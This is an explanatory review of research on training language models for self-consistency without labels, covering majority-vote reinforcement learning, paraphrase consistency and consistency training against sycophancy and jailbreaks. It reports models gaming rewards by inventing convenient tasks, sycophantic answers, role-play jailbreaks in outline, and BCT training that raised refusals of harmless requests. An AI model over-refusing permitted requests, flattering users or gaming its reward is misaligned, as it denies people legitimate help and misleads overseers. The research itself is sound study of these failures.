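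Sharpening on one problem can still help with another. In one experiment, researchers chose 32 problems on which almost every majority answer was wrong and trained a model on those alone. The model became more certain of its wrong answers, yet its accuracy on two other sets of competition problems rose. To explain this, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in the votes across a whole batch have a component in common. If they don't, they could partly cancel, leaving whatever the updates share, such as more careful reasoning. According to the paper, it is still unsettled when label-free training works.

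Whether training collapses also depends on the number of questions. Over 600 steps, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 questions but collapsed with 512 or more. The 32- and 512-question results were the same in all three repetitions. With few questions, the model seems to memorise an answer to each one without changing its general behaviour.

Better starting models also last longer under majority-vote training. He and colleagues recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards agreed with the correct ones, which ranged from 34 for OLMo-2-7B to 383 for Qwen3-8B-Base. When trained on correct answers instead, OLMo gained 0.4 percentage points on AIME 2024 and Qwen3-8B-Base gained 17.1. The five other models fell between these two on both measures. A short run of majority-vote training can therefore show whether a model already has enough knowledge of a subject for further training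 to help.

### How correct minority answers disappear

Average accuracy can rise while a model gets worse on particular questions. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual maths problems through training, with 64 votes per problem and no KL penalty. Overall, 21.6% of problems became "degraded" and only 0.7% counted as "learned". The results on the MATH-500 problems varied greatly between models:

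| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Degraded | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.9% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.2% | 81.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9% | 89.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The definitions of degraded and learned problems make the comparison between them look worse than it is. A problem counts as degraded if at least half of the model's responses are correct at the start and that share then falls by more than 20 percentage points. It counts as learned only if the share rises from below 15% to at least 50%, so a problem that improves from 30% to 90% is left out. The starting share is also averaged over the first three checkpoints, which can hide fast early gains. Qwen3-4B improved by 36 points although almost none of its problems counted as learned.

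The Llama figures are also hard to reconcile. Llama's degraded problems lost 63 points on average, and even if every problem ended as high as its category allows, the final accuracy would be about 45%, not the reported 52.1%. The reported figure may come from an earlier checkpoint or a different scoring method. The exact 31-to-1 ratio of degraded to learned problems therefore deserves little weight.

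Among the Llama problems that ended up degraded or always wrong, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time at first, but almost never by the last third of training. On these problems, 41.1% of samples were correct while the majority answer was still changing often, but only 3.3% were correct once it had settled. Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the correct answer can still win, the correct-answer extinction window.

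While the majority answer is still changing, their remedy reduces the main reward and gives a small reward to any minority answer that appears in at least a quarter of the rollouts. It also often skips updates on problems where a once-disputed majority has become firm. For Llama, this cut the share of degraded problems from 53.8% to 24.0% and raised accuracy from 52.1% to 57.3%. But it can't identify which minority answer is correct. On the cinema question, where "1925" and "the 1920s" each have a 30% share, it would protect both.

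Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating System Bias in Self-Rewarding RL*, compared the harm from rewarding wrong answers with the harm from withholding rewards from right ones. Both errors occur when the cinema model's label is "1923", because the 40% of responses that match it are wrongly rewarded and the 30% that correctly say "1925" get no reward. Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on synthetic arithmetic problems and altered the correct rewards in controlled ways. With the total amount of error held constant, rewarding wrong answers did more harm. Self-rewarding methods shifted toward this kind of error as training went on.

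That is an argument for giving no reward when the vote is close. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as the label only if its share of the vote and its lead over the runner-up are both large enough. *Learning What to Practice* similarly filters out questions where the top two answers are too close. On the cinema question, a strict threshold would stop the training from reinforcing "1923". It wouldn't teach the model to express doubt, though, because a response that admits doubt still gets no reward.

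Tan and colleagues instead had several models vote, since different models are less likely to make the same mistake. This did 13.6% better than the best method that used a single model's own rewards, and came within 3.6% of training on correct answers.

### Confident answers, not vague ones

These experiments produced two of the five outcomes that people call bland, first the confident majority answer and then, after collapse, the constant answer. The text around the final "1" was nonsense, but the answer was definite.

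As in voting without training, majority voting here uses only the final answer and discards any doubt expressed around it, so the reward doesn't directly encourage or discourage hedging, though it could still cause hedging indirectly. Shafayat and colleagues also count votes only from responses with a final answer in the expected format, so an evasive response without one can't win the vote.

### Whether "I don't know" could win the vote

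If the system that extracts the answers accepts "I don't know", it competes like any other answer. Its effect then depends on how often the model says it and how varied the alternatives are, as in these three imaginary questions:

| What the model says before training | What the vote rewards | Is that desirable? |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" 55%, the correct answer 45% | "I don't know" | No, because the model is right whenever it answers |
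| "I don't know" 45%, one wrong answer 55% | The wrong answer | No |
| "I don't know" 30%, ten wrong guesses at 7% each | "I don't know" | Yes |

The vote can therefore favor the wrong choice between abstaining and answering, because it measures how often the model abstains, not whether it would be right if it answered. A reward that included a penalty for abstaining would have to use the correct answers.

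Training could also collapse onto "I don't know". That response fits any question about a date, a name or a number, so it could become the constant answer for factual questions, as 1 did for maths. No published experiment seems to have tested this. The nearest evidence concerns refusals of harmful requests. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that majority-vote training made a model refuse more when most of its responses were already refusals. This effect was stronger than the reinforcement of harmful responses, whose extracted answers were more varied. More refusals were desirable for harmful requests, but they often wouldn't be for factual questions.

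*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025), which aims to make a model better at identifying its own limits, comes closest to rewarding agreement about abstention. The model generates tasks that it classes as feasible or infeasible for itself, then judges the feasibility of each task eight times. The reward is the share of judgments that agree with the majority, so eight judgments of "infeasible" get the same reward as eight of "feasible", whether or not they are correct.

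The models soon learned easy ways to produce agreement between samples. Kale and Dhami noticed that certain keywords and phrases produced more agreement, and that the models were inventing tasks that were too simple or too complex. For example, a text-only model's samples can easily agree that it can't generate an image. The researchers therefore filtered out tasks that mentioned images, video or model training, and tasks too similar to earlier ones. Answering "infeasible" did become an easy way to earn the reward, but the models did this by inventing convenient tasks, not by refusing users' questions.

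After 30 rounds, both models scored better on a test of whether a model's judgments match its own earlier claims about what it can do. They also scored better on SelfAware, which tests whether a model can separate answerable from unanswerable questions.

| Model | Consistency, before → after | SelfAware F1, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.6% → 43.0% | 56.1% → 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.2% → 48.3% | 62.2% → 68.3% |

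The paper's headline gains of 28% and 12% are relative to the starting scores. For Llama they amount to 9.4 and 7.0 percentage points.

It isn't clear how much of the gains came from the agreement reward. The listed settings run the judging step at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable token. Eight judgments of the same task should then be nearly identical, so almost every task would get the same full reward. Without a comparison run that used random rewards, we can't rule out that the gains came partly from practice on such tasks.

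The scores also don't show that the models learned their limits. A model can improve on the consistency test just by inventing easier tasks. F1 combines the share of flagged questions that are unanswerable with the share of unanswerable questions that the model flags. The test used 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions. If F1 was computed with unanswerable questions as the positive class, a model that called all 1,000 unanswerable would score 66.7%, which is higher than the trained Llama's score and only slightly below the trained Qwen's.

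The "infeasible" label also covers tasks a model can't do and tasks it won't do. For example, Qwen applied it to a request for code to extract private details from customers' emails, which a model may be able to write but should refuse. Kale and Dhami don't report refusal rates, so their results can't show whether the models became better at recognising unanswerable questions or just called more questions unanswerable. Separate error rates for answerable and unanswerable questions would distinguish the two.

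## Training on agreement across paraphrases

Rewarding agreement between samples of one prompt doesn't directly address a model changing its answer when the user rewords the question. To address this, developers train the model to answer different wordings consistently. Training a medical model with this objective alone made it answer "yes" to every question. A similar reward made a system that answers questions from documents more consistent, with little change in judged accuracy. This is the main evidence against the worry about vague answers, but the system's developers didn't report how specific its answers were.

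Models change their answers to reworded questions often enough to make such training attractive. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on four datasets of factual and mathematical questions. It removed the randomness of sampling and checked that the paraphrases kept the meaning, but the models' answers still changed with the wording.

Ordinary training can also fix much of this inconsistency. In *Beyond Compression* (2026), Qwen3-4B solved 26% of maths problems in all three of their wordings before its usual post-training, and 84% afterwards. A wording counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. So when agreement training makes a model more consistent, some of the gain may come from the model getting better at the task.

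### Where the method comes from

Consistency regularization began as a way to train classifiers when only a few examples have labels. *Semi-Supervised Learning via Compact Latent Space Clustering* (2018) traces it to a 1995 result about adding noise to a model's inputs, which researchers applied to unlabelled data in 2014. A developer takes an unlabelled photo x, makes an altered copy x̂, for instance by cropping it, and penalizes the difference between the classifier's two outputs:

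$$L=d\big(f(x),\,f(\hat x)\big)$$

According to *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018), d is typically the squared difference or the KL divergence, and training usually treats the output for the original photo as a fixed target. *A Survey on Deep Semi-supervised Learning* (2021) sets out the method's underlying assumption that realistic changes to an input shouldn't change the output. A second loss, computed on the labelled photos, teaches the classifier what the photos show. A classifier that gave every photo the same label would do badly on this loss.

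Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, applied the idea to language models without using labelled examples. They wrote each classification task as several different prompts and trained the model to match its answer under one prompt to its answer under another, a method they call swarm distillation. It improved the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter T0 model on nine of 11 datasets, by up to 10.6 points.

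Without labels, though, the model sometimes ended up giving every input the same label, which satisfies the loss perfectly. Zhou and colleagues made this less likely by training only a small set of added parameters, a technique called LoRA. They also stopped training before Fleiss' kappa went into a steady decline. Kappa compares the agreement between prompts, P, with the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, given how often the model uses each label:

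$$\kappa=\frac{P-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Suppose a model answers "yes" to half of a set of questions, and its answers under different prompts agree 90% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.80. If training makes the model answer "yes" 98% of the time, agreement might rise to 97%, but chance agreement rises to about 96%, so kappa falls to 0.23.

Kappa can therefore help detect constant answers. It would probably miss coarsening, because a model that replaces each year with the right decade still gives different answers to different questions.

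### A chest X-ray model that answered yes to everything

The clearest failure is the medical image model mentioned earlier, from *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*. Sadanandan and Behzadan wanted MedGemma-4B to give the same answer to "Is there evidence of pneumothorax?" (a collapsed lung) and "Does this show a pneumothorax?" Their prompt told the model to reply only "Yes" or "No". If p and q are its probabilities of "yes" under the two wordings, the loss was

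$$L=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)\big]$$

When trained on this loss alone, the model began answering "yes" to every question within one pass through the data. Accuracy fell from 84% to about 50%, the share of questions whose correct answer was "yes".

A model that gave every question a 50/50 answer would also have a loss of zero. This model may have settled on "yes" partly because a general lean toward "yes" can reduce the loss on many questions at once. With two options, the loss equals ½(p − q)(a − b), where p and q are the probabilities of "yes" under each wording and a and b are the corresponding log-odds. If the log-odds are 2 and −1, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.27 and the loss is 0.92. Adding 5 to both log-odds makes the probabilities 0.999 and 0.98 and cuts the loss to 0.03, although the gap between the log-odds is still 3. The lean can't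 be the whole explanation, because the gap between the model's log-odds also shrank to almost nothing.

Sadanandan and Behzadan then added a loss for wrong answers, with equal weight, and trained on 500 pairs of wordings. These are the results on 158 test questions:

| | Before | After training on both losses |
|---|---|---|
| Questions whose answer changed with the wording | 23 (14.6%) | 7 (4.4%) |
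| Correct answers | 133 (84.2%) | 130 (82.3%) |
| Average gap in log-odds between wordings | 1.63 | 0.33 |

The model now answered "yes" 76 times and "no" 82 times, close to the true split of 79 each. On questions about X-rays from a Spanish hospital, which were not in the training data, the rate of changed answers fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

The accuracy term clearly prevented the constant answer. The paper reports no run with the accuracy term alone, so it is harder to tell how much the consistency term added. In preliminary experiments, giving accuracy more weight reduced the gain in consistency, which suggests that the consistency term contributed.

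Training a model to agree across paraphrases doesn't always make it more consistent. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) added a consistency loss to a small classifier trained on labelled user requests. On one dataset, consistency barely moved (89.4% to 89.0%). On another, where the classifier was only about 22% accurate, consistency fell from 66.5% to 58.8%. The paper suggests that the classifier's ordinary training already grouped similar requests together, and that the altered examples, which had words swapped, deleted or repeated, may have added noise.

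The MedGemma experiment also couldn't have produced vague answers, because the researchers looked only at the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

### Consistent answers that ignore the evidence

A model that gives different answers to different questions can still be consistent for a bad reason, such as ignoring the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested for this in *PSF-Med* by replacing the X-rays with blank grey images and checking how many answers stayed the same.

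| Model | Answer changed with the wording | Answer unchanged with a blank image |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% |

MedGemma-27B's answers depended little on the image, as the second column shows, even though they were the most consistent of the three models'. A model that changes its answers more often doesn't always rely more on the image, though. CheXagent changed its answers most often but relied on the image less than MedGemma-4B did. For a text model, the equivalent check would be to remove the key fact or document from the prompt and see whether the answer changes.

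*PSF-Med* also shows how an evaluation can hide hedging. Its scoring excluded replies that couldn't be classified as yes or no, which made up 3.2% to 8.7% of responses, depending on the model. Many of these were refusals or hedges such as "possibly" or "cannot determine". If a model learned to say "possibly" on the questions where its answers conflict, those questions would be excluded and its score would improve. Anyone using such a benchmark to judge agreement training should report the share of excluded replies before and after training.

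### Voting across wordings

The majority-vote reward has a counterpart for paraphrases. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, trained models without correct labels, using 4 to 15 prompt formats for each dataset:

1. Find the model's preferred label under each format.
2. If more than half of the formats give the same label, use it as the target. Otherwise, skip the question.
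3. Train the model to give that label under every format.
4. Also pull the formats that disagreed, or agreed with less confidence, toward the average of the most confident formats in the majority.

Across 11 datasets, this raised agreement between formats from 66.9% to 78.5% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Its average F1, a measure of accuracy that allows for uneven labels, rose from 47.5 to 56.5. Leaving out step 4 lowered F1 by only 0.6 points, so nearly all the improvement came from the vote. In the same test, swarm distillation raised F1 by only 1.4 points and slightly reduced agreement.

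As with voting between samples, the method helped less where the majority was often wrong. On WiC, where the task is to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Qwen's agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.0% while F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, agreement rose from 59.5% to 65.1% while F1 fell from 35.4 to 29.8. Both models became more consistent but less accurate, and neither had a vague label to choose.

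The vote needs no correct labels, but Hejabi and colleagues used them to choose which version of the model to keep. That choice would have screened out a collapsed version, so the results don't show that the vote is safe without labels. They also note they didn't test open-ended answers, calibration or abstention.

### Con-RAG and open-ended answers

Open-ended answers leave much more room for vagueness. Researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland trained models to keep such answers consistent when a question is reworded in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards*, posted in October 2025 and later revised. Their method, Con-RAG, is for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the best passages to answer from. Rewording a question can change which passages the system finds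 as well as how the model reads them.

For each question, they wrote six paraphrases and sampled four rollouts for each, or 24 in all. A rollout's reward is its average similarity to the rollouts for the other paraphrases:

$$r_{ij}=\frac{1}{(n-1)g}\sum_{u\neq i}\;\sum_{m=1}^{g}\mathrm{sim}(o_{ij},\,o_{um})$$

Here oᵢⱼ is rollout j for paraphrase i, n is the number of paraphrases (6) and g is the number of rollouts per paraphrase (4). The full formula compares each rollout with 20 others. To save computing time, the researchers compared each rollout with only three, one from each of three randomly chosen paraphrases.

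The experiments tested Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of questions with long answers, ELI5 (requests for simple explanations) and Natural Questions (questions from web searches). The reward did not use correct answers. A larger model judged whether answers to different wordings of the same question matched and whether each answer was correct.

| | ELI5, before | ELI5, after | Natural Questions, before | Natural Questions, after |
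|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged consistency | 62.8 | 72.7 | 53.2 | 59.3 |
| Judged accuracy | 74 | 78 | 61 | 59 |
| Word overlap between answers (BLEU) | 8.6 | 14.6 | 14.2 | 22.8 |
| Overlap with a reference answer (ROUGE) | 21.9 | 24.2 | 26.9 | 23.5 |

So rewarding agreement alone did not destroy accuracy here, although it had for MedGemma. The researchers suggest that correct answers recur across wordings and documents more often than invented ones, so rewarding agreement favours content the documents support.

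The changes in accuracy are too small to mean much. The table's accuracy figures are all whole percentages, as they would be with 100 test questions, and the paper gives no error bars. A smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B, improved far more on ELI5, from 38% to 58%. But Qwen reached 52% without this training when it sampled its words with moderate randomness instead of always choosing the most probable one. Much of the 20-point gain may therefore reflect a poor baseline.

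### Why word overlap may not favour vague answers

The similarity measure was BLEU-2. It calculates the share of one answer's words and the share of its two-word sequences that also appear in the other answer, then takes the geometric mean of the two shares. It lowers the score if the first answer is shorter than the second.

This measure rewards similar wording more than similar content. "The cinema opened in 1923" scores 0.77 against "The cinema opened in 1925", which contradicts it, but only 0.32 against "It opened its doors in 1923", which agrees with it.

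Applied to the cinema model from earlier, BLEU-2 gives the vague answer the lowest reward:

| Answer | Start | Reward, BLEU-2 | Reward, no contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The cinema opened in 1923" | 40% | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| "The cinema opened in 1925" | 30% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| "The cinema opened in the 1920s" | 30% | 0.74 | 1.00 |

Con-RAG's results are therefore evidence about a reward that behaves somewhat like exact match. They don't show what would happen under a rule that only forbids contradictions, which is the rule most likely to produce vague answers.

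In longer answers, BLEU could still favour vagueness. Specific details vary from one explanation to the next, while phrases such as "there are several reasons for this" recur, so dropping details can increase the overlap. The penalty for short answers wouldn't prevent this, because it only applies when one answer is shorter than another, and all the answers could get shorter together.

The researchers also tried a reward based on BERTScore, which compares meanings using a language model's representations of the words. On Natural Questions, word overlap between answers was lower than with the BLEU reward (18.5 instead of 22.8), but judged consistency (60.1) and accuracy (60) hardly differed. The gain in consistency therefore doesn't depend on the model repeating the same phrases. Two vague answers can have the same meaning, though, so this doesn't show whether the answers lost detail.

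### What Con-RAG's tests could detect

The researchers report accuracy partly to show that the answers hadn't become generic. But the accuracy judge checked only whether an answer was factually correct, and broad answers usually are. The consistency judge was stricter. It was instructed to reject two long answers that gave different information, so it should reject a vague answer paired with a specific one, but it would accept two equally vague answers.

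Training responses were also limited to 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. That is enough for a direct answer and a few details, but a full explanation has many more details that a model could leave out.

The paper doesn't measure length or detail. Its closest measure is ROUGE, which would fall if a model left out relevant facts. On Natural Questions, ROUGE fell from 26.9 to 23.5 with Con-RAG. It was between 22.6 and 25.6 in every other Con-RAG test on those questions, so the drop wasn't limited to one run. However, different wording would also lower ROUGE, which is a poor guide to quality on these questions. A model fine-tuned on the reference answers scored 36.8, but the judge considered only 22% of its answers correct. On ELI5, Con-RAG raised ROUGE. The drop on Natural Questions is a good reason to check for lost detail, but it doesn't show that any was lost.

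The best place to check is where different wordings led the system to different documents. For the 31% of Natural Questions with the least overlap between documents, judged consistency rose from 41.5 to 55.2. Where the documents were mostly the same, it rose only from 64.9 to 67.5. The system could give matching answers from different documents by leaving out whatever only one of them contains. Applying the entailment test described earlier to the answers from before and after training would show how often that happened. The researchers have released their code, so others could run this comparison.

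### The transfer test for safe answers

The researchers checked whether the model had learned generic "safe" answers by training it on one dataset and testing it on the other. They reasoned that stock answers suited to ELI5 would be wrong on Natural Questions, so a model that relied on them would stay consistent while its accuracy fell sharply.

| Tested on | Model | Judged accuracy | Judged consistency |
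|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5 | Untrained | 74 | 62.8 |
| ELI5 | Trained on Natural Questions | 74 | 69.5 |
| Natural Questions | Untrained | 61 | 53.2 |
| Natural Questions | Trained on ELI5 | 57 | 56.8 |

Accuracy didn't collapse in either direction, which is good evidence that the model hadn't memorised stock answers. The test is much less useful for detecting a general habit of leaving out details. Broad statements tend to be true on any dataset, so a model with that habit would carry it over and its accuracy would stay about the same. The results therefore fit a model that had learned to be consistent, but they also fit one that had learned to give less specific answers across the board.

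### The KL penalty and the warning signs

For the long answers, the researchers used a KL penalty with a strength β of 0.05 to keep the model from settling on trivial answers. Their advice depends on whether the developer has correct answers:

- With correct answers, add a reward for accuracy and leave out the KL penalty.
- Without them, start with a β of about 0.05. Choose the final value by having a judge score accuracy on a small set of held-out questions. The training reward is no guide, because it keeps rising as the penalty gets weaker.

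The second piece of advice is sound, but choosing β with a judge that checks only accuracy could still allow vague answers. The judge should score specificity too.

The paper also gives no results for long answers without the penalty, so it isn't clear that the penalty prevented a collapse. A penalty weight of 0.05 is fairly weak by the formula given earlier for majority voting. If one answer's reward stays 0.2 above another's, the odds of the first answer over the second can grow by a factor of e^(0.2/0.05), or about 55. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, as this recipe does, usually makes the penalty even weaker.

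The researchers recommend increasing β if any of these signs appears during training:

- Word overlap between answers rises while judged consistency or accuracy falls.
- Responses get shorter.
- Distinct-n falls, meaning that a smaller share of the word sequences in the responses are different from one another.
- The KL divergence from the original model grows rapidly.

The model fine-tuned on reference answers illustrates the first sign. On Natural Questions, its word overlap was 37.1, up from 14.2 for the untrained model, but its judged consistency was only 36.2, down from 53.2. It had learned a common style but still gave conflicting information. A model that gave the same broad, true answer to every wording wouldn't show this sign. Its judged consistency would rise and its accuracy would hold steady, just as they would if training had succeeded.

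Length and distinct-n are more likely to detect lost detail, but the paper reports neither for any model. They are also imperfect, since a vaguer answer can be longer ("in the 1920s" versus "in 1923").

### What the reward did to short answers

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes close to separating the effects of rewarding agreement and rewarding accuracy. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B on TriviaQA, a set of short-answer trivia questions, with each reward alone and with both together.

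| Reward | Reply matches the correct answer exactly | Correct answer appears anywhere in the reply | Judged consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.0% | 58.0% | 73.0 |
| Agreement only | 51.5% | 59.0% | 79.0 |
| Accuracy only | 54.0% | 60.4% | 75.0 |
| Both | 60.0% | 68.0% | 81.8 |

The researchers cite the rise from 42.0% to 51.5% as evidence that agreement alone can improve accuracy. But the share of replies containing the correct answer rose by only one point, so most of the gain seems to come from the model dropping extra words around correct answers it was already giving.

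Those words may have been hedges, explanations or padding, and the paper doesn't distinguish them. But the replies matched a specific answer more often, so they did not become vaguer overall. This fits the prediction that rewards resembling exact match make answers blunter. Using both rewards together raised the share of replies containing the correct answer by ten points, much more than either reward did alone.

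### Other experiments on open-ended answers

Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, tried to reward informativeness directly. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to give equally informative job and investment advice whether the user was male or female. One part of the reward was higher when the two answers had similar entropy, and another was higher when their entropy was high. They meant the second part to prevent uniformly short answers and a KL penalty to prevent generic ones.

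Average entropy barely changed overall, from about 4.52 to 4.51. For job advice, it stayed at 4.56 for men and fell from 4.62 to 4.56 for women. For investment advice, it rose from 4.35 to 4.45 for men and fell from 4.56 to 4.48 for women.

These figures are weak evidence that the advice stayed informative, because entropy here measures how evenly a text uses its symbols. Values near 4.5 are typical of the characters in ordinary English, so vague advice would score about as well as precise advice. Two answers could also have equal entropy and recommend different jobs. The differences between men and women weren't statistically significant even before training.

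*Don't Peek at the Answer* tested a related reward on WritingBench, a set of open-ended writing tasks. The reward favoured low entropy in the answer, so it measured the model's certainty on a single prompt rather than its agreement across paraphrases. Training directly on this reward ended in collapse. When the researchers stopped the reward from acting directly on the words of the answer, scores fell at first, then recovered and stayed much higher. A similar change might help with paraphrase rewards, but a test would need to measure how specific the answers are as well as their quality scores.

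## Training for the same answer whatever the user's framing

Training on paraphrases usually treats all wordings of a question equally. When a user adds an opinion or a misleading hint, a developer can instead train the model to copy its answer to the question without the addition. This leaves less room for vagueness, because a vague reply scores well only if the original answer was vague too. But in the best-known experiment, the model began refusing more harmless requests. In a related experiment, where models had to match their behaviour to their own stated rules, the rules were often reduced to "be safe" until the researchers added safeguards.

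### Copying the answer to the plain question

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the main method, known as BCT. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, later applied it at Google DeepMind to harmful requests and to a frontier model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Irpan and colleagues illustrate the steps with a sum:

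1. Take a clean prompt, such as "What is 2+2?"
2. Record the model's own answer, "4".
3. Add a misleading cue to make a wrapped prompt, "A math expert usually answers 5. What is 2+2?"
4. Train the model to answer "4" to the wrapped prompt.

This training doesn't require anyone to supply the correct answer. When Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo against one kind of biasing cue, biased reasoning in response to that cue fell by 86% on tasks outside the training data. It also fell by an average of 37% for other kinds of cue.

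The recorded answers give the model a fixed target. Suppose a user tells the cinema model, "My guidebook says 1930. When did the cinema open?" If the model gives answer i with frequency qᵢ when there is no hint, and with probability pᵢ when there is one, the average loss is

$$L=-\sum_i q_i\ln p_i$$

The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. If the model keeps its usual probabilities of 40% for "1923", 30% for "1925" and 30% for "the 1920s", the loss is 1.09. If it instead says "the 1920s" 98% of the time and each year 1% of the time, the loss is 3.23, even though it would get almost the maximum score of 1 under a rule that only forbids contradictions.

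The squared loss can make a model indecisive by pulling two conflicting probabilities to their average. A fixed target also avoids this problem. If a model's probability of "yes" is 0.8 for the clean prompt and 0.2 for the wrapped one, BCT raises the 0.2 to 0.8 instead of moving both to 0.5.

However, BCT can't distinguish a misleading cue from a useful one. If the guidebook gave the true date, 1925, the same training would teach the model to ignore it. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that models might learn to ignore too much information.

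Their own method, activation consistency training (ACT), compares the model's internal activations instead of its words. It uses the residual stream, the running state that each layer of the model reads and adds to. If h(x) is that state at layer l and token position t, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\text{current}}(x_{\text{wrapped}})-h_{\text{original}}(x_{\text{clean}})\big\|^2\Big]$$

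The average covers only the tokens that both versions share at the end of the prompt. The target is again fixed because it comes from the model before training. A model with the same internal state for every prompt would have a high loss, because the original states differ between prompts.

Irpan and colleagues first tested the idea by copying the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B while it read wrapped prompts. The model then resisted the user's suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. ACT trains the model to produce similar activations without the copying.

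### Resisting the user's suggestion

The sycophancy test used multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The first three columns of figures show how often each model avoided that answer, and the last three show its accuracy on the same questions without the suggestion.

| Model | Resisted, before | Resisted, BCT | Resisted, ACT | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, BCT | Accuracy, ACT |
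|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

Both methods helped the Gemma models a good deal and Gemini only slightly. Accuracy mostly held steady, so the models were still committing to answers. But multiple-choice questions leave little room for vagueness, and a reply that picked no option would have counted as resisting the suggestion.

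The source of the target answers affected accuracy. Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% when Irpan and colleagues trained it on answers from the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo.

### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

The second experiment used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse, for example by telling it to play a character who never says no. Irpan and colleagues collected harmful requests that each model refused when they were stated plainly but answered when they were put inside a jailbreak. They then trained each model to refuse the jailbroken versions too.

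They also tested the models on harmless requests that look harmful, 86 from the XSTest dataset and 105 from WildJailbreak. Refusing such requests is a clear form of evasion. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, including two comparison methods that used the same kind of training data.

| Training | Harmful requests answered, ClearHarm | Harmful requests answered, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
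|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Copying an older model's refusals | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

BCT nearly eliminated the jailbreaks, but refusals of harmless WildJailbreak requests rose from about 2% to 27%. That increase is far too large to be chance. The drop on XSTest is about ten prompts, and the confidence intervals overlap.

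The most likely cause is that every target answer in the training data was a refusal, so the model never saw a suspicious-looking request that it should answer. DPO, which trains a model to prefer one response to another, used the same refusals as its preferred responses and hurt results on WildJailbreak even more. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in harmless requests with helpful answers, which is standard practice, would fix the problem, but they didn't test it.

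The way they chose the final model also contributed to the loss of helpfulness. They picked the version with the best balance of safety and helpfulness on separate validation prompts, and some other BCT settings reduced helpfulness less but gave smaller safety gains. The four Gemma models lost less helpfulness under BCT, between 3 and 8 points on WildJailbreak and no more than 3.5 on XSTest.

These figures count only refusals, so they wouldn't show whether BCT had made answers to harmless requests vaguer. The judge model is also imperfect, agreeing with the researchers on 79% of a deliberately difficult sample of replies to harmless requests.

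ACT caused fewer refusals of WildJailbreak requests than BCT but blocked far fewer jailbreaks. It also produced more evasion without refusal. When a role-play prompt asked for help making an illegal drug, the BCT-trained Gemini refused outright, while the ACT-trained one stayed in character and talked about the dangers without giving instructions. Evasion is fine for that request, but if the model did the same on an ordinary question, a search for refusal phrases would be unlikely to catch it.

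### When the reference answer is already evasive

BCT trains a model to repeat its answer to the clean prompt, even when that answer is flawed. Suppose a model answers "Sources differ" when asked plainly about the cinema, but says "1925" when the user explains that the date is for a plaque. If BCT treated the explanation as an irrelevant cue, it would train the model to say "Sources differ" both times. If the model hedges on 11% of the plain questions it gets right, it will learn to hedge at about that rate when the same questions come with added framing.

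A developer should therefore check the clean answers before using them as targets. Irpan and colleagues did this for safety, keeping only prompts on which the model already behaved well. For factual questions, the equivalent would be to drop questions the model evades even though it can answer them when forced to.

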